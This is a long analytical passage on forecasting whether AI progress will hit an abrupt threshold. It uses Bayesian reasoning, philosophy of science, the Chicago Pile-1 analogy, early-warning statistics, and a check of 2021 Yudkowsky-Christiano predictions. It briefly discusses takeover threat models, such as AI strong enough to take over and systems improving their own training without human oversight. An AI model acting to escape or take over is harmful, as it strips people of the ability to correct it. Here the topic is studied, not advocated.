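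Christiano, Ngo and colleagues later discussed what AI should be compared with. Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the history of steam engines and telescopes almost irrelevant, because how important people consider an invention has no effect on the physics. He argued that general intelligence had already taken over the world once, in humans, and compared relying on a base rate for all technology to doubting that a bookshop sells books because most shops don't. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, preferred to start with the base rate, using 5% as an illustration, and to move away from it only for a specific reason. For the atomic bomb, "entirely new physics" would have been such a reason. He saw nothing comparable in AI, where he thought general systems might just be larger versions of existing ones.

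Which precedents apply depends on the kind of threshold. Byrnes's new algorithm would be like new physics, so the atomic bomb and ceramic superconductors are fair comparisons. If AI becomes general through larger models and better training, aeroplanes and computers are closer precedents. A self-sustaining loop in AI research is more like the Industrial Revolution, when growth changed the factors driving it, but a new generation of AI models can take months, compared with about 25 years for a human generation.

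## Does normal-looking data count against a threshold model?

Historical precedents help people judge how likely an abrupt break is before they look at AI's own record. Suppose someone has done this and gives a threshold model 30% credence and a gradual model the other 70%. The figures are only an illustration. Bayes's rule describes how an observation should change this belief:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

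If smooth progress is equally likely under the threshold and gradual models, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so another smooth year doesn't favor either. The threshold model stays at 30% and the gradual model at 70%, however long the smooth record becomes.

### Where does the model put the break?

Suppose we start with 30% credence in the threshold model and 70% in the gradual model. If the threshold model puts the break at one of the next ten doublings of AI capability, each equally likely, the first five have a one-half chance of all being smooth, while under the gradual model they are certain to be. Observing five smooth doublings therefore halves the odds on the threshold model from 30:70 to 15:70, and credence in it falls to about 18%. If the threshold model instead puts the break at the full automation of AI research, which no company has reached, it also predicts those five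 smooth doublings, and credence stays at 30%.

| Where the threshold model puts the break | Credence after 5 smooth doublings | After 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One of the next 10 doublings, equally likely | 18% | 0% |
| Any doubling, with a 5% chance at each | 25% | 20% |
| One of the next 100 doublings, equally likely | 29% | 28% |
| Full automation of AI research, not yet reached | 30% | 30% |

The chance of a break in the near future can rise even as credence in the threshold model falls. In the first row, the chance of a break at the very next doubling is 3% at the start, 3.5% after five smooth doublings and 4.1% after nine. It rises because, if the threshold model is right, the break must come within the fewer doublings that remain, and this outweighs the fall in credence.

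### Evidence that both camps expect

Some striking observations have a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning they are about equally likely under both views. In the joint statement that Asterisk published in 2025, both camps thought it possible that AI would outscore human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither camp would have been very surprised if AI systems at the end of 2029 still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris. So a record score is weak evidence of an approaching break, and a failed booking is weak evidence of a slow future.

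*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) proposes a "Forecastability Test", in which AI remains in a "normal-science regime" as long as simple scaling models keep predicting its performance. This is a reasonable description of the present but a weak forecast, because under a threshold model the scaling models would also work until the break.

Critics often call threshold models unfalsifiable for this reason. Commenting on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett complained that MIRI's researchers rarely make new predictions about what will happen before an AI catastrophe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of "AI 2027", replied that falsifiability is a "symmetric two-place relation". If two theories make the same predictions until some date, neither can be tested against the other until then. A critic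 may still prefer one of them, but only on other grounds, such as how plausible it was to begin with. Barnett did not think Kokotajlo's own views were unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed forecasts for the next several years.

The symmetry holds only if both theories are equally definite. A break would refute the claim that no break will ever happen, but no observation could refute the claim that one will happen some day. Smooth data barely count against a vague threshold model, as the third row of the table shows for ten smooth doublings. But that model also gives people little reason to worry about any particular doubling, since it puts the chance of a break at the next one at only 0.3%.

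### What would change the 30%?

An observation that is four times as likely under the threshold model as under the gradual model would raise credence in the threshold model from 30% to about 63%. If people look for the observation and don't find it, credence falls by an amount that depends on how likely the observation was under the threshold model. If it had an 80% chance under the threshold model and a 20% chance under the gradual model, its absence cuts credence to about 10%. If the chances were 40% and 10%, its absence cuts credence only to about 22%.

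An observer's expected gains and losses in confidence must balance. In the 80% and 20% case, the observer has a 38% chance of seeing the result, which would raise their estimate from 30% to 63%, and a 62% chance of not seeing it, which would lower their estimate to 10%. Weighted by those chances, the two new estimates average 30%. The AI researcher Alex Turner used this principle against MIRI in the same discussion. He argued that if progress in language models had made MIRI's researchers more confident, some other course of events would have had to make them less confident, so their theory must have been testable all along. Another commenter pointed out that people can also learn from reasoning alone, as mathematicians do. A better argument about feedback loops could therefore justify an estimate above 30%, even though another smooth year could not.

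Tests that can distinguish a threshold model from a gradual one are hard to find. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers in interviews which milestones would change their minds. Coding ability came up eight times, and one participant suggested an AI that could write 10,000 lines of code without an error. Several pointed to the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. These milestones help show how capable AI is, but AI would also reach them if progress were gradual.

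One participant suggested looking for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive, which is a better test if the forecasters also name a date. If people stay at their old tasks, the bottleneck formula allows a tenfold speed-up only once AI does at least 90% of the work. Most gradual theorists would be surprised to see such a speed-up within a few years, but it would mainly support the claim about bottlenecks and be little evidence about whether r, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

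*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* also includes a "Self-Improvement Loop Test", which is met if systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight. This test is closer to the mechanism than the test of scaling models, but "materially" needs to be quantified because AI already contributes to AI research to some extent.

### Bread, chickens and emeralds

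Philosophers have long known that a pattern can hold in every observed case and then fail. In *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, Norton (2004) recalls David Hume's remark that although bread has always nourished us, this doesn't guarantee that it will in future. He also quotes William Stanley Jevons, who wrote in 1874 that an apparent law may hold without exception up to a certain point and "then suddenly break down".

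Bertrand Russell gave the best-known example in *On Induction*, a chapter of his 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. A man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Russell thought the chicken would have benefited from "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature". He distinguished crude regularities from the laws behind them. Most unsupported objects fall, but balloons rise, and the same laws of motion and gravitation explain both. Similarly, a smooth trend in AI may depend on companies hiring more people and buying more computers. A forecaster who knows this, rather than only extending the line, can ask what will happen when AI replaces the people.

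Russell still held that repetition makes a general law more probable. This happens in the first row of the table, where five smooth doublings raise credence in the gradual model from 70% to 82%. In the last row they don't change that credence, because all five were certain to be smooth under the threshold model too.

But the chicken example is a poor argument for expecting a break. A chicken that predicted its death every morning would have been wrong every day but one. People can predict the chicken's death because they have seen other chickens killed, but nobody has seen a society fully automate its AI research.

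Nelson Goodman sharpened Hume's problem with an invented word. Something is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a future date *t*, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so merely counting emeralds supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after *t* will be blue. The date in the definition doesn't set "grue" apart from "green", because someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", Goodman's word with the two colours swapped, would need a date to define "green".

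The hypothesis that AI progress will be smooth until full automation and explosive afterwards fits every measurement so far as well as permanently smooth progress does. It has the same structure as Goodman's "grue", which describes things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Norton replies that "green" and "grue" are equally well supported only if we know nothing else that distinguishes them. For emeralds we do, because nothing in their chemistry depends on when somebody looks at them. But in AI research there is a reason to expect a change at full automation, because research effort then stops depending on hiring.

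A serious threshold model therefore needs a mechanism, which an arbitrary one lacks. The mechanism may still be wrong, since progress will explode only if r is above 1.

### Popper, Lakatos and theories that predict little

In his lecture *Science* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a confirmation counts only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people who did not know the theory would have expected to fail. For example, Einstein's theory of gravitation predicted that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If astronomers had found no shift in 1919, that would have been strong evidence against the theory.

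Popper contrasted this with the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained a child's case without having met the child and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that the new case had presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold, meaning that Adler would count the case as support even though it hadn't tested his theory. A threshold theorist who counts another normal year as support makes the same mistake, as does a gradual theorist who counts that year as evidence against a threshold at full automation.

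Popper's standard has limits as a guide to what to believe. He thought Freud's and Adler's theories were untestable, but accepted that they might be right about some important things. As Norton explains elsewhere, when Popper called a theory "corroborated", he meant only that it had survived severe tests. His account therefore gives no probability for a threshold model that has not yet faced such a test.

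A true theory can also predict how a process ends without predicting much about what happens before then. One commenter on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* gave the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. It will almost certainly decay within an hour, but nobody can predict the minute, and an atom that is about to decay looks the same as any other. But physicists know the half-life because they have watched many similar atoms, and there are no similar cases for AI.

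Another commenter answered that a good theory of where things end up usually implies something about what happens on the way. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can tell people where to look for it beforehand, even without knowing its colour. The bottleneck model is more like the asteroid example, because it predicts how much research should speed up at each level of automation, while Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm is closer to the atom example.

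Imre Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, objected that scientists rarely drop a theory just because a fact contradicts it. They adjust secondary assumptions instead, often rightly. He proposed judging a whole research programme over time. A progressive programme predicts surprising facts that turn out to be true, as when Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which happened after both men had died. A degenerating programme explains events only after they happen. His example was Marxism, whose bold predictions, in his view, failed and were then explained away by Marxists.

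On this standard, AI's smooth progress does not favour a threshold model if its supporters only explain afterwards why the break hasn't happened yet. They would do better to predict, for instance, how fast research will move once AI does half of the work. Lakatos's earlier formulation, in *Science as Successful Prediction*, also compares theories with their rivals. It accepts a theory only if it correctly predicts new facts that its rival does not, so neither camp can meet the standard where both make the same predictions about the next few years.

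Lakatos also wanted people to be lenient with young research programmes, which may take decades to produce results, but he didn't say when that leniency should end. The lack of a time limit is tolerable in physics but awkward for AI if a break could come within a few years.

### Thresholds that move

One way to tell a legitimate threshold from an evasive one is to ask its supporters to name in advance a measurable quantity, the value at which they expect the break, and their reason for expecting it. They should also say how much confidence they would lose if AI passed that value and nothing unusual happened.

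Suppose a theorist has 30% credence in an abrupt break, with 15 points on milestone A and 15 on milestone B. If AI passes A uneventfully, that credence should fall to about 18%. A theorist who still gives 30%, now claiming to have meant B all along, has ignored the evidence. If the 30% were split evenly across three milestones, it should fall to 12.5% after two uneventful ones. Supporters may keep the mechanism and move the threshold, but they have to lower their credence each time a milestone passes without a break.

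The same rule applies to dates. Suppose a threshold theorist gives full automation a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and a gradual theorist gives it no chance. If it hasn't arrived by then, a 30% credence in the threshold theorist's model also falls to 18%. That 18% applies to the mechanism and the date together, so the mechanism alone may deserve more.

Moving a threshold is justified if better measurement shows that AI never reached it. For example, a company might announce that AI does all its research even though people still choose which experiments to run. To reduce disputes about whether AI has reached the threshold, forecasters could define full automation as the point at which removing every human researcher would hardly slow progress. They should also say how soon after that point they expect progress to accelerate. If research then ran without people for two years and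 kept slowing down, it would be evasive to reply that people were still building the data centres.

Generality thresholds are harder to specify. Yudkowsky called GPT-3's generality shallow, and he may well have been right. But without an agreed measure of depth, someone could say the same of every later system. Byrnes's threshold isn't on any curve people now measure, although his claim about the limits of language models is testable.

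### Gradual views can move too

Supporters of gradual models can also explain away a break. Yudkowsky guaranteed in 2021 that after any fast takeoff, someone would search the development history and find earlier systems that foreshadowed it. He noted that there was an almost critical nuclear pile in Chicago an hour before the first critical one. Almost any event looks continuous on some measure, so a gradual theorist who can choose the measure afterwards can almost always find one that shows no break.

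In their Asterisk statement, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. They also make the bold prediction that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. But they say their framework could survive a more gradual route to strong AGI, and they define strong AGI partly by its environment. If a laboratory built a system that surpassed top experts on every test, they could still deny that it was strong AGI until it had worked in the outside world. To avoid using these qualifications to explain away a failure, they would need to specify how gradual the route must be and which real-world tasks count.

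Christiano's economic test is more exact. He already gives a fast takeoff a substantial chance, so if one happened he would have to give up much, but not all, of his confidence in his view. A fast takeoff also wouldn't prove there was a threshold, because steady growth in a small AI sector can produce the same result.

Theorists who expect gradual progress should therefore state in advance the largest acceleration their view allows. They might predict, for example, that the pace of software progress will never more than double within a year. In the worked example based on Li and colleagues' averages, the pace rises 3.6-fold in the year after full automation, which would refute that prediction.

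### Evidence that comes too late

The evidence that could decide between the two models may arrive too late to use. MIRI gave this as one reason for not building demonstrations of dangerous AI, saying that by the time the abilities it fears most can be shown, "it will be too late". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue in a 2025 book that engineers can test their ideas only on AI that is too weak to take over, and that those ideas must then work the first time on AI that is strong enough to do so.

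Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that there is a long continuum between a powerless system and one that could take over the world. They place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't defeat humanity. They expect AI to pass through similar stages, giving people time to notice and correct problems, as developers did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if its only testable predictions are about future superintelligent AI.

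That criticism is fair when a theory makes no claims about present systems. But the existence of intermediate stages doesn't show how long they will last. People can learn from each stage if AI takes ten years to pass through them, but may not finish investigating the first problem if it takes ten weeks. The corrections developers made between GPT-1 and GPT-5 are weak evidence on this point, because most threshold models also predict that developers will have plenty of time before the break.

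Evidence can still be ambiguous after the threshold is crossed. In Li and colleagues' example, the pace of progress has not quite doubled by month eight, but the equation breaks down before month 17. A government that waited for a clear doubling and then needed nine months to act would be too late.

Waiting helps test a threshold model only if it is likely to bring informative evidence. Suppose someone has 30% credence in a model that puts the break at one of the next ten doublings, each equally likely. Five doublings without a break would lower that credence to about 18%, but there is a 15% chance that the break happens during those five. If the model instead puts the break at full automation, more smooth benchmark scores before then would not help show whether the model is true, although people could use the time to find cheaper or better precautions.

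This doesn't justify every precaution against an untestable danger. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 10 if there is a break. It is worth taking if you think a break is 30% likely, because it saves 3 units on average, but not if you think a break is 5% likely, because it then saves only half a unit. Someone who believes in a full-automation threshold can't use smooth data to choose between these figures, so the decision depends on how good the argument for the mechanism is and on measurements of the quantities in it, such as r and the share of research that still needs people.

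## Would there be warning signs before a threshold?

Threshold theorists often use the first nuclear pile as their example, and its builders had plenty of warning. Enrico Fermi's team built it in Chicago in the autumn of 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. Some uranium atoms split on their own and release neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of next-generation neutrons that each neutron produces. Below *k* = 1, the sum that described Turing's subcritical mind applies, so each stray neutron leads to 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons in all, or 1,000 at *k* = 0.999. At *k* = 1 the reaction sustains itself. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* points out that the analogy with AI concerns this change within a single pile, not the jump in explosive power in 1945.

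### How Fermi's team foresaw the critical layer

A quantity heading for infinity is hard to extrapolate, but its reciprocal, 1 − *k*, falls to zero. Fermi's team tracked *R*²/*A*, which behaves in much the same way. *R* is the pile's effective radius, and *A* is the radioactivity of a piece of indium foil that they left near the centre of the pile every night and measured in the morning. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official history of the bomb project, explains that if the materials would only just sustain a reaction in an infinitely large pile, *A* would grow with the square of *R*, and *R*²/*A* would stay constant. With better materials, *R*²/*A* falls as the pile grows and reaches zero at the critical size. The next table gives some of the readings from Fermi's report, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952).

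| Layers | Activity *A* (counts per minute) | *R*²/*A* |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | no limit | |

From layer 15 to layer 45, the activity doubled about every six layers. Someone who plotted only the activity would have seen steady exponential growth for more than half of the construction and expected about 3,800 counts at layer 54, less than a third of the true figure. *R*²/*A*, however, fell towards zero throughout. A straight line through its values at layers 29 and 36 reaches zero at layer 49, and a line through its values at layers 51 and 54 reaches zero at layer 56, where Fermi put the critical point. The earlier estimate was therefore seven layers too early, which was an error on the safe side, and the estimates became more accurate as the pile grew.

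The team needed these measurements because their earlier calculations were well off. Smyth says the pile became critical at three quarters of the height in the most cautious estimates. Long before then, the builders had inserted strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and they removed the strips once a day to check how close the pile was to becoming critical. They stopped building about one layer past the critical size.

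The warning came dozens of layers before the pile went critical, although Yudkowsky is right that an almost critical pile existed only an hour before the critical one. His account in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* mentions Fermi's calculation that *k* would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the safe outcome to Fermi's understanding of the physics and says nobody can model AI even a fraction as well. This is a fair point, since the team could foresee the critical layer only because they knew what to plot. Even good physicists can miss something that matters only at higher power. The same page cites the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test, which was three times as powerful as expected because a form of lithium that the designers had thought inert took part in the reaction.

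### From 0.999 to 1.001

A chain reaction just above the threshold grows slowly. Yudkowsky compares *k* = 0.999 with *k* = 1.001 and is right that only the second reaction keeps growing, but at 1.001 the number of neutrons takes 693 generations to double. Fermi's pile reached about 1.0006 with all the cadmium out, which means 1,155 generations per doubling. Fermi reports that the intensity doubled about once a minute.

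The average generation lasted about a twentieth of a second because a small share of the neutrons emerge seconds after an atom splits. If *k* had been about 0.65% above the critical value, the reaction could have kept going without these delayed neutrons. According to the Los Alamos report *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, the number of neutrons then doubles in a small fraction of a second. The first run stayed far below that level. In a recollection published by the Nuclear Museum, Fermi says the event "was not spectacular, no fuses burned, no lights flashed".

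A chain reaction is therefore more abrupt the further it goes past the threshold and the shorter each generation is. If an AI feedback loop had a multiplication factor of 1.001 and each round took three months, its output would take about 170 years to double. The feedback equation for fully automated research behaves similarly. It reaches infinity after about 17 months in the worked example, where r = 1.4, but would take more than 50 years at r = 1.01.

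Yudkowsky's comparison therefore supports a sharp difference in the final outcome but not a sharp change in the months around the threshold. For a sharp change, AI research would have to go well past the critical point quickly. It might do so more easily than the pile did, because better AI could take over more of the research and so raise the multiplication factor. In the pile, *k* stayed where the builders set it, since the neutrons couldn't add uranium.

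### Could anyone track *k* in AI research?

AI research has a rough equivalent of *k*. Suppose each doubling of the software's efficiency adds φ doublings of research effort, where φ is 0 if people do all the work and 1 if AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers. If each doubling of research effort produces r doublings of efficiency, then one doubling of efficiency leads to rφ more, so *k* equals rφ. The loop sustains itself when rφ is above 1. At r = 1.4, this happens once φ passes 0.71, but at r = 0.8 it never happens, because φ is at most 1.

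If φ rises slowly, progress speeds up well before the threshold. When the human research staff grows at a constant rate *n* and φ stays fixed for long enough, software settles at a growth rate of

r(1 − φ)*n* / (1 − rφ)

At r = 1.4, software efficiency grows 1.7 times as fast at φ = 0.5 as at φ = 0, 2.5 times as fast at φ = 0.6, and 15 times as fast at φ = 0.7. Researchers could plot the time efficiency takes to double, as Fermi's team plotted *R*²/*A*, and see it approach zero.

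But φ can stay low even when AI does most of the tasks. In the strict bottleneck model, where people keep their old tasks and every task is essential, φ stays low until AI takes over the last tasks. If AI does 99% of the work a thousand times as fast as people, φ is only about 0.09, because doubling the AI's speed barely shortens a project held up by the people's work. With r = 1.4, *k* is then about 0.13. When AI takes over the last 1%, φ becomes 1 and *k* jumps to 1.4. Measuring *k* beforehand would give no warning of this jump, just as Fermi's team would have had none if it had added most of the pile's layers at once. Whether *k* gives a warning therefore depends on how well AI can make up for the tasks it can't yet do.

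### Slower recovery near a tipping point

Fermi also noticed that his pile became sluggish near the critical point. With a control rod one centimetre from the critical position, the intensity took hours to respond. Researchers use the term "critical slowing down" for the way many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed the evidence that this slowing could warn of critical transitions in systems as different as lakes, brains and the climate. Dakos (2011) reprints the review in *Expecting the Unexpected*.

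In a shallow lake, for example, underwater plants keep the water clear, and clear water lets the plants grow. Fertiliser running off nearby fields weakens this feedback for years with little visible effect, until the plants die and the lake turns murky. Cutting the fertiliser to its earlier level may not bring the plants back. Dakos compares the lake's state to a ball in a valley that gets shallower as conditions worsen. The ball still rests near the bottom, but it takes longer to roll back after each push.

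Suppose that a fraction α of any deviation from the resting state remains at the next measurement, and that random shocks with variance σ² add to it each time (σ here has nothing to do with substitution between tasks). The variance *V* of the measurements must then satisfy *V* = α²*V* + σ², so

*V* = σ² / (1 − α²)

| Correlation between successive values, α | Steps until half of a shock has faded | Variance |
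|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3σ² |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3σ² |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50σ² |

As the tipping point approaches, α rises towards 1. Successive measurements become more alike and their variance grows, even if the shocks are no larger. An observer can look for both changes without knowing how the system works, which is the method's main appeal.

Controlled experiments have confirmed the theory. Researchers have found critical slowing down in lasers and nerve cells, and warning signals in laboratory populations, including water fleas and yeast, as they gradually worsened the conditions. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), ecologists added predatory fish to a lake over three years while monitoring a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

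The evidence from nature is less direct. Dakos and colleagues found that successive values in climate records became more alike before each of eight abrupt climate changes, including the shift about 34 million years ago that left Antarctica covered in ice. Some systems also flicker between two states before they settle in the new one. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes lake sediments that record years of this flickering before the water turned permanently murky.

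### Where the signals fail

A system can shift abruptly without first becoming less stable, as when a rare storm pushes a healthy lake into the murky state. Conditions may also change too fast for any trend to show in the measurements. Critical slowing down gives no warning in either case. The method also produces false alarms, for instance when shocks get bigger and raise the variance. Even a true signal may not mean a collapse is coming. Dakos notes that recovery can also slow down before milder, reversible changes.

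Early warning signals have performed poorly in long records from real lakes. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023), O'Brien, Deb and colleagues examined plant-like and animal plankton separately in nine lakes. Only four of the 18 records showed the pattern of a critical transition. Most indicators did no better than chance, even though the researchers processed the data in the way that most helped the indicators predict the known transitions. Indicators that combined several species did slightly better, and a machine-learning model did poorly. The researchers concluded that ecologists should look for methods that don't assume a critical transition.

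Boettiger and Hastings found in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) that common indicators can have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions. Their second paper that year, *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, identifies a bias in the historical evidence. It describes a Californian trial in which the prosecution argued that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. That doesn't make a matching suspect almost certainly guilty, because several innocent people may match in a large enough population. Similarly, a stable system rarely collapses by chance, but someone who studies only systems that collapsed may select many of these rare cases.

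To test this, they simulated populations under constant conditions, so that no tipping point was approaching, and 266 collapsed by chance. Many of those had shown rising variance and increasingly similar successive values beforehand. A population can cross the threshold by chance only through a quick run of losses, which looks like slow recovery. A method that fitted a specific model of an approaching tipping point did not give these false alarms. Repeated experiments avoid the bias because researchers can count the runs that didn't collapse.

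Histories of technology can have the same bias. Someone who starts with the superconductors of 1986 and looks backwards will find the earlier oxides that suggested a break was coming, but will miss the materials that looked equally promising and didn't lead to one.

### Does AI progress have a resting state?

A lake returns to clear water after a small disturbance, but AI has no fixed level of capability to return to. An analyst could subtract the trend and study the fluctuations around it, as climate researchers do, though Dakos warns that the results depend on the method of subtraction. That choice would matter even more for AI, where the trend accounts for most of the change. Detecting a rise in the similarity of successive values can also take a long series, and AI companies release only a few major models a year. A change in release schedules or tests could easily make the fluctuations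 larger for reasons unrelated to a threshold.

Slower recovery may also be the wrong sign to look for. In the simple model with *k* = rφ, growth tends to return to its steady rate after a shock. If r and λ are both 1.4 and the research staff grows 2.4-fold a year, half of a small disturbance fades in about seven months when AI does none of the research, and in about two years at the threshold. Recovery slows as the threshold nears but never stops, whereas the steady growth rate rises without limit. Measuring recovery on these timescales would take decades, so the growth rate is much better to watch.

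Researchers have had more success predicting abrupt changes in single neural networks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network that showed grokking, or delayed generalisation, did a kind of arithmetic. They could then measure that mechanism forming steadily while the network's score on new examples was still flat. Like Fermi's team, they had to understand the process before they knew what to measure. The same year, Pascal Notsawo and colleagues reported that oscillations early in training could help predict whether a network would generalise much later. They could check this by training many similar networks, which isn't possible for AI progress as a whole because it happens only once.

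### How soon could an ideal observer tell?

An observer might instead try to detect an intelligence explosion after it has begun, from the timing of improvements alone. Li and colleagues worked out how long this would take in a model where improvements arrive at random intervals. The average interval stays the same if growth is steady, but gets shorter after every improvement in an explosion. Individual intervals vary so much that several short ones in a row may be due to chance.

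The observer sees every improvement and knows the initial rate and how much each improvement would speed up the next if growth were explosive. After a set number of improvements, the observer decides once whether growth is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The table uses the earlier worked example, and "left" refers to the time remaining before the equation reaches infinity.

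| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left | Share of the expected total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 60% |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 33% |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 9% |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 1% |

The warning comes earlier when improvements are small, because the observer has more of them to time. If each improvement speeds up the next by half as much, the observer needs to see about 1.6 times as many, but about twice as many occur over the same amount of progress. With doublings, progress is already about 11 times as fast as at the start by the time the observer has seen nine. Nobody knows which row is most realistic, because the size of an "idea" in the model has no direct counterpart in the data.

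Real observers would usually have less information, because they see papers and product releases rather than every useful improvement, and they don't know the initial rate exactly. Li and colleagues' calculations suggest that not knowing the rate would raise the number of improvements needed by about 60%, though they haven't proved this. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily slight, no fixed number would be enough. The test also assumes that any acceleration starts on a known date, and it allows only one decision, so applying it again after every improvement would produce more false alarms.

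However, real observers can also use information that the model leaves out. If they can find out whether humans or AI are doing the research, they don't have to infer everything from timing. A company that knows AI has taken over the last of its research tasks has a reason to expect acceleration before any appears in the data.

Explosive growth that comes in equal steps has a theoretical early-warning signal, a regular ripple in the rate of improvements when the observer measures time backwards from the explosion. If each improvement doubles the speed of progress, the ripple changes the rate by a few parts in a thousand trillion. It reaches 11% only if each improvement makes progress ten times as fast. The observer would also need to know the date of the explosion to line up the ripples.

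Suppose a government needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of being ready before the equation breaks down. If improvements come as doublings, it has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In the worked example, the expected doubling time is 4.5 months when full automation begins, so the government would have to start before then. Starting on the first day of full automation would give it an 86% chance of being ready in time. If improvements were only 1% each, starting that day would almost certainly be early enough, but waiting for the result of the statistical test would leave only about ten months.

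In the version with doublings, the remaining time averages 4.2 times the current doubling time, with a 90% chance of being between 2.1 and 7.1 times. These figures hold however long the explosion has lasted, so forecasts never become more precise in relative terms. Li and colleagues therefore suggest tying plans to the current doubling time instead of a calendar date.

Tadepalli's central estimate implies that efficiency doubles about every nine months, which is still above the 5.6-month mark, though the underlying estimates vary widely. If automating the last tasks suddenly made research several times faster, the doubling time could fall quickly from nine months to well below 5.6.

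## What have threshold theorists predicted, and how did it turn out?

In September 2021, during an argument on Discord about Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano pressed Yudkowsky to name something that would happen before the end of the world if Yudkowsky's view of AI was right. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's model "predicts crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand", so he couldn't tell what it ruled out. A threshold model that makes no predictions about the period before the threshold could still be right, but events in that period aren't evidence for it. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was treating such events as evidence when he said that AlphaGo and GPT-3 had surprised people with gradualist views.

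Yudkowsky had already said that his confident claims were about AI far above human level, and that he expected turbulence before then. Christiano later argued that someone who thinks anything could happen should be surprised each time the boring thing happens. Yudkowsky then said he would have no right to feel very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's then-new coding model, stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. In the comments on the published transcript, he acknowledged that both men would probably forecast the near future by extending straight lines. Christiano said that in that case Yudkowsky shouldn't point to the result in five years as a success. Those five years have now passed, and the few definite forecasts in the exchange can be checked.

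### Output stayed on trend, but investment did not

Yudkowsky's clearest forecast was that world output would stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. He argued that cleverness produces economic gains only when it is great enough to get past regulators. A laboratory can design a vaccine in a day, for example, but then needs years to get permission to sell it.

So far, output has done what he expected. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate that building data centres has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, less than two months of ordinary growth. The effect is small because most of the equipment is imported. Including the stock market boom, the gain is about 0.6%. These figures leave out any effect of AI on productivity. Furman sees signs of a small increase there, but calls them "debatable and not large". In *Artificial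 Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also found small effects on productivity. They think its recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI.

But this was a safe forecast. World output was growing by 3–4% a year, and Christiano didn't expect AI to change that immediately either. He did think the world would very likely see a year of 10% growth before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if it clearly came from AI, would sound much more like Christiano's view coming true. Christiano later made his forecast more exact, giving a better than 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. The two views therefore differ on output mostly for years that haven't happened yet.

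They disagreed much more sharply about money. Christiano estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. He expected this spending to grow into the trillions as company valuations soared, companies rushed to build chip factories, and the prices of the factories' inputs rose steeply. He thought AI revenue would probably reach the trillions too. Yudkowsky called all this "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, because he expected regulation to keep AI from earning the profits that would attract so much investment.

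In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) puts the combined capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. He expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026, and estimates that investment in American data centres will total about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. Capital spending isn't the same as research spending, and some of it serves other parts of these businesses, but these five companies alone are on course to spend over $1.2 trillion across 2025 and 2026. Carollo and colleagues also report higher prices for memory chips and other inputs, as Christiano expected.

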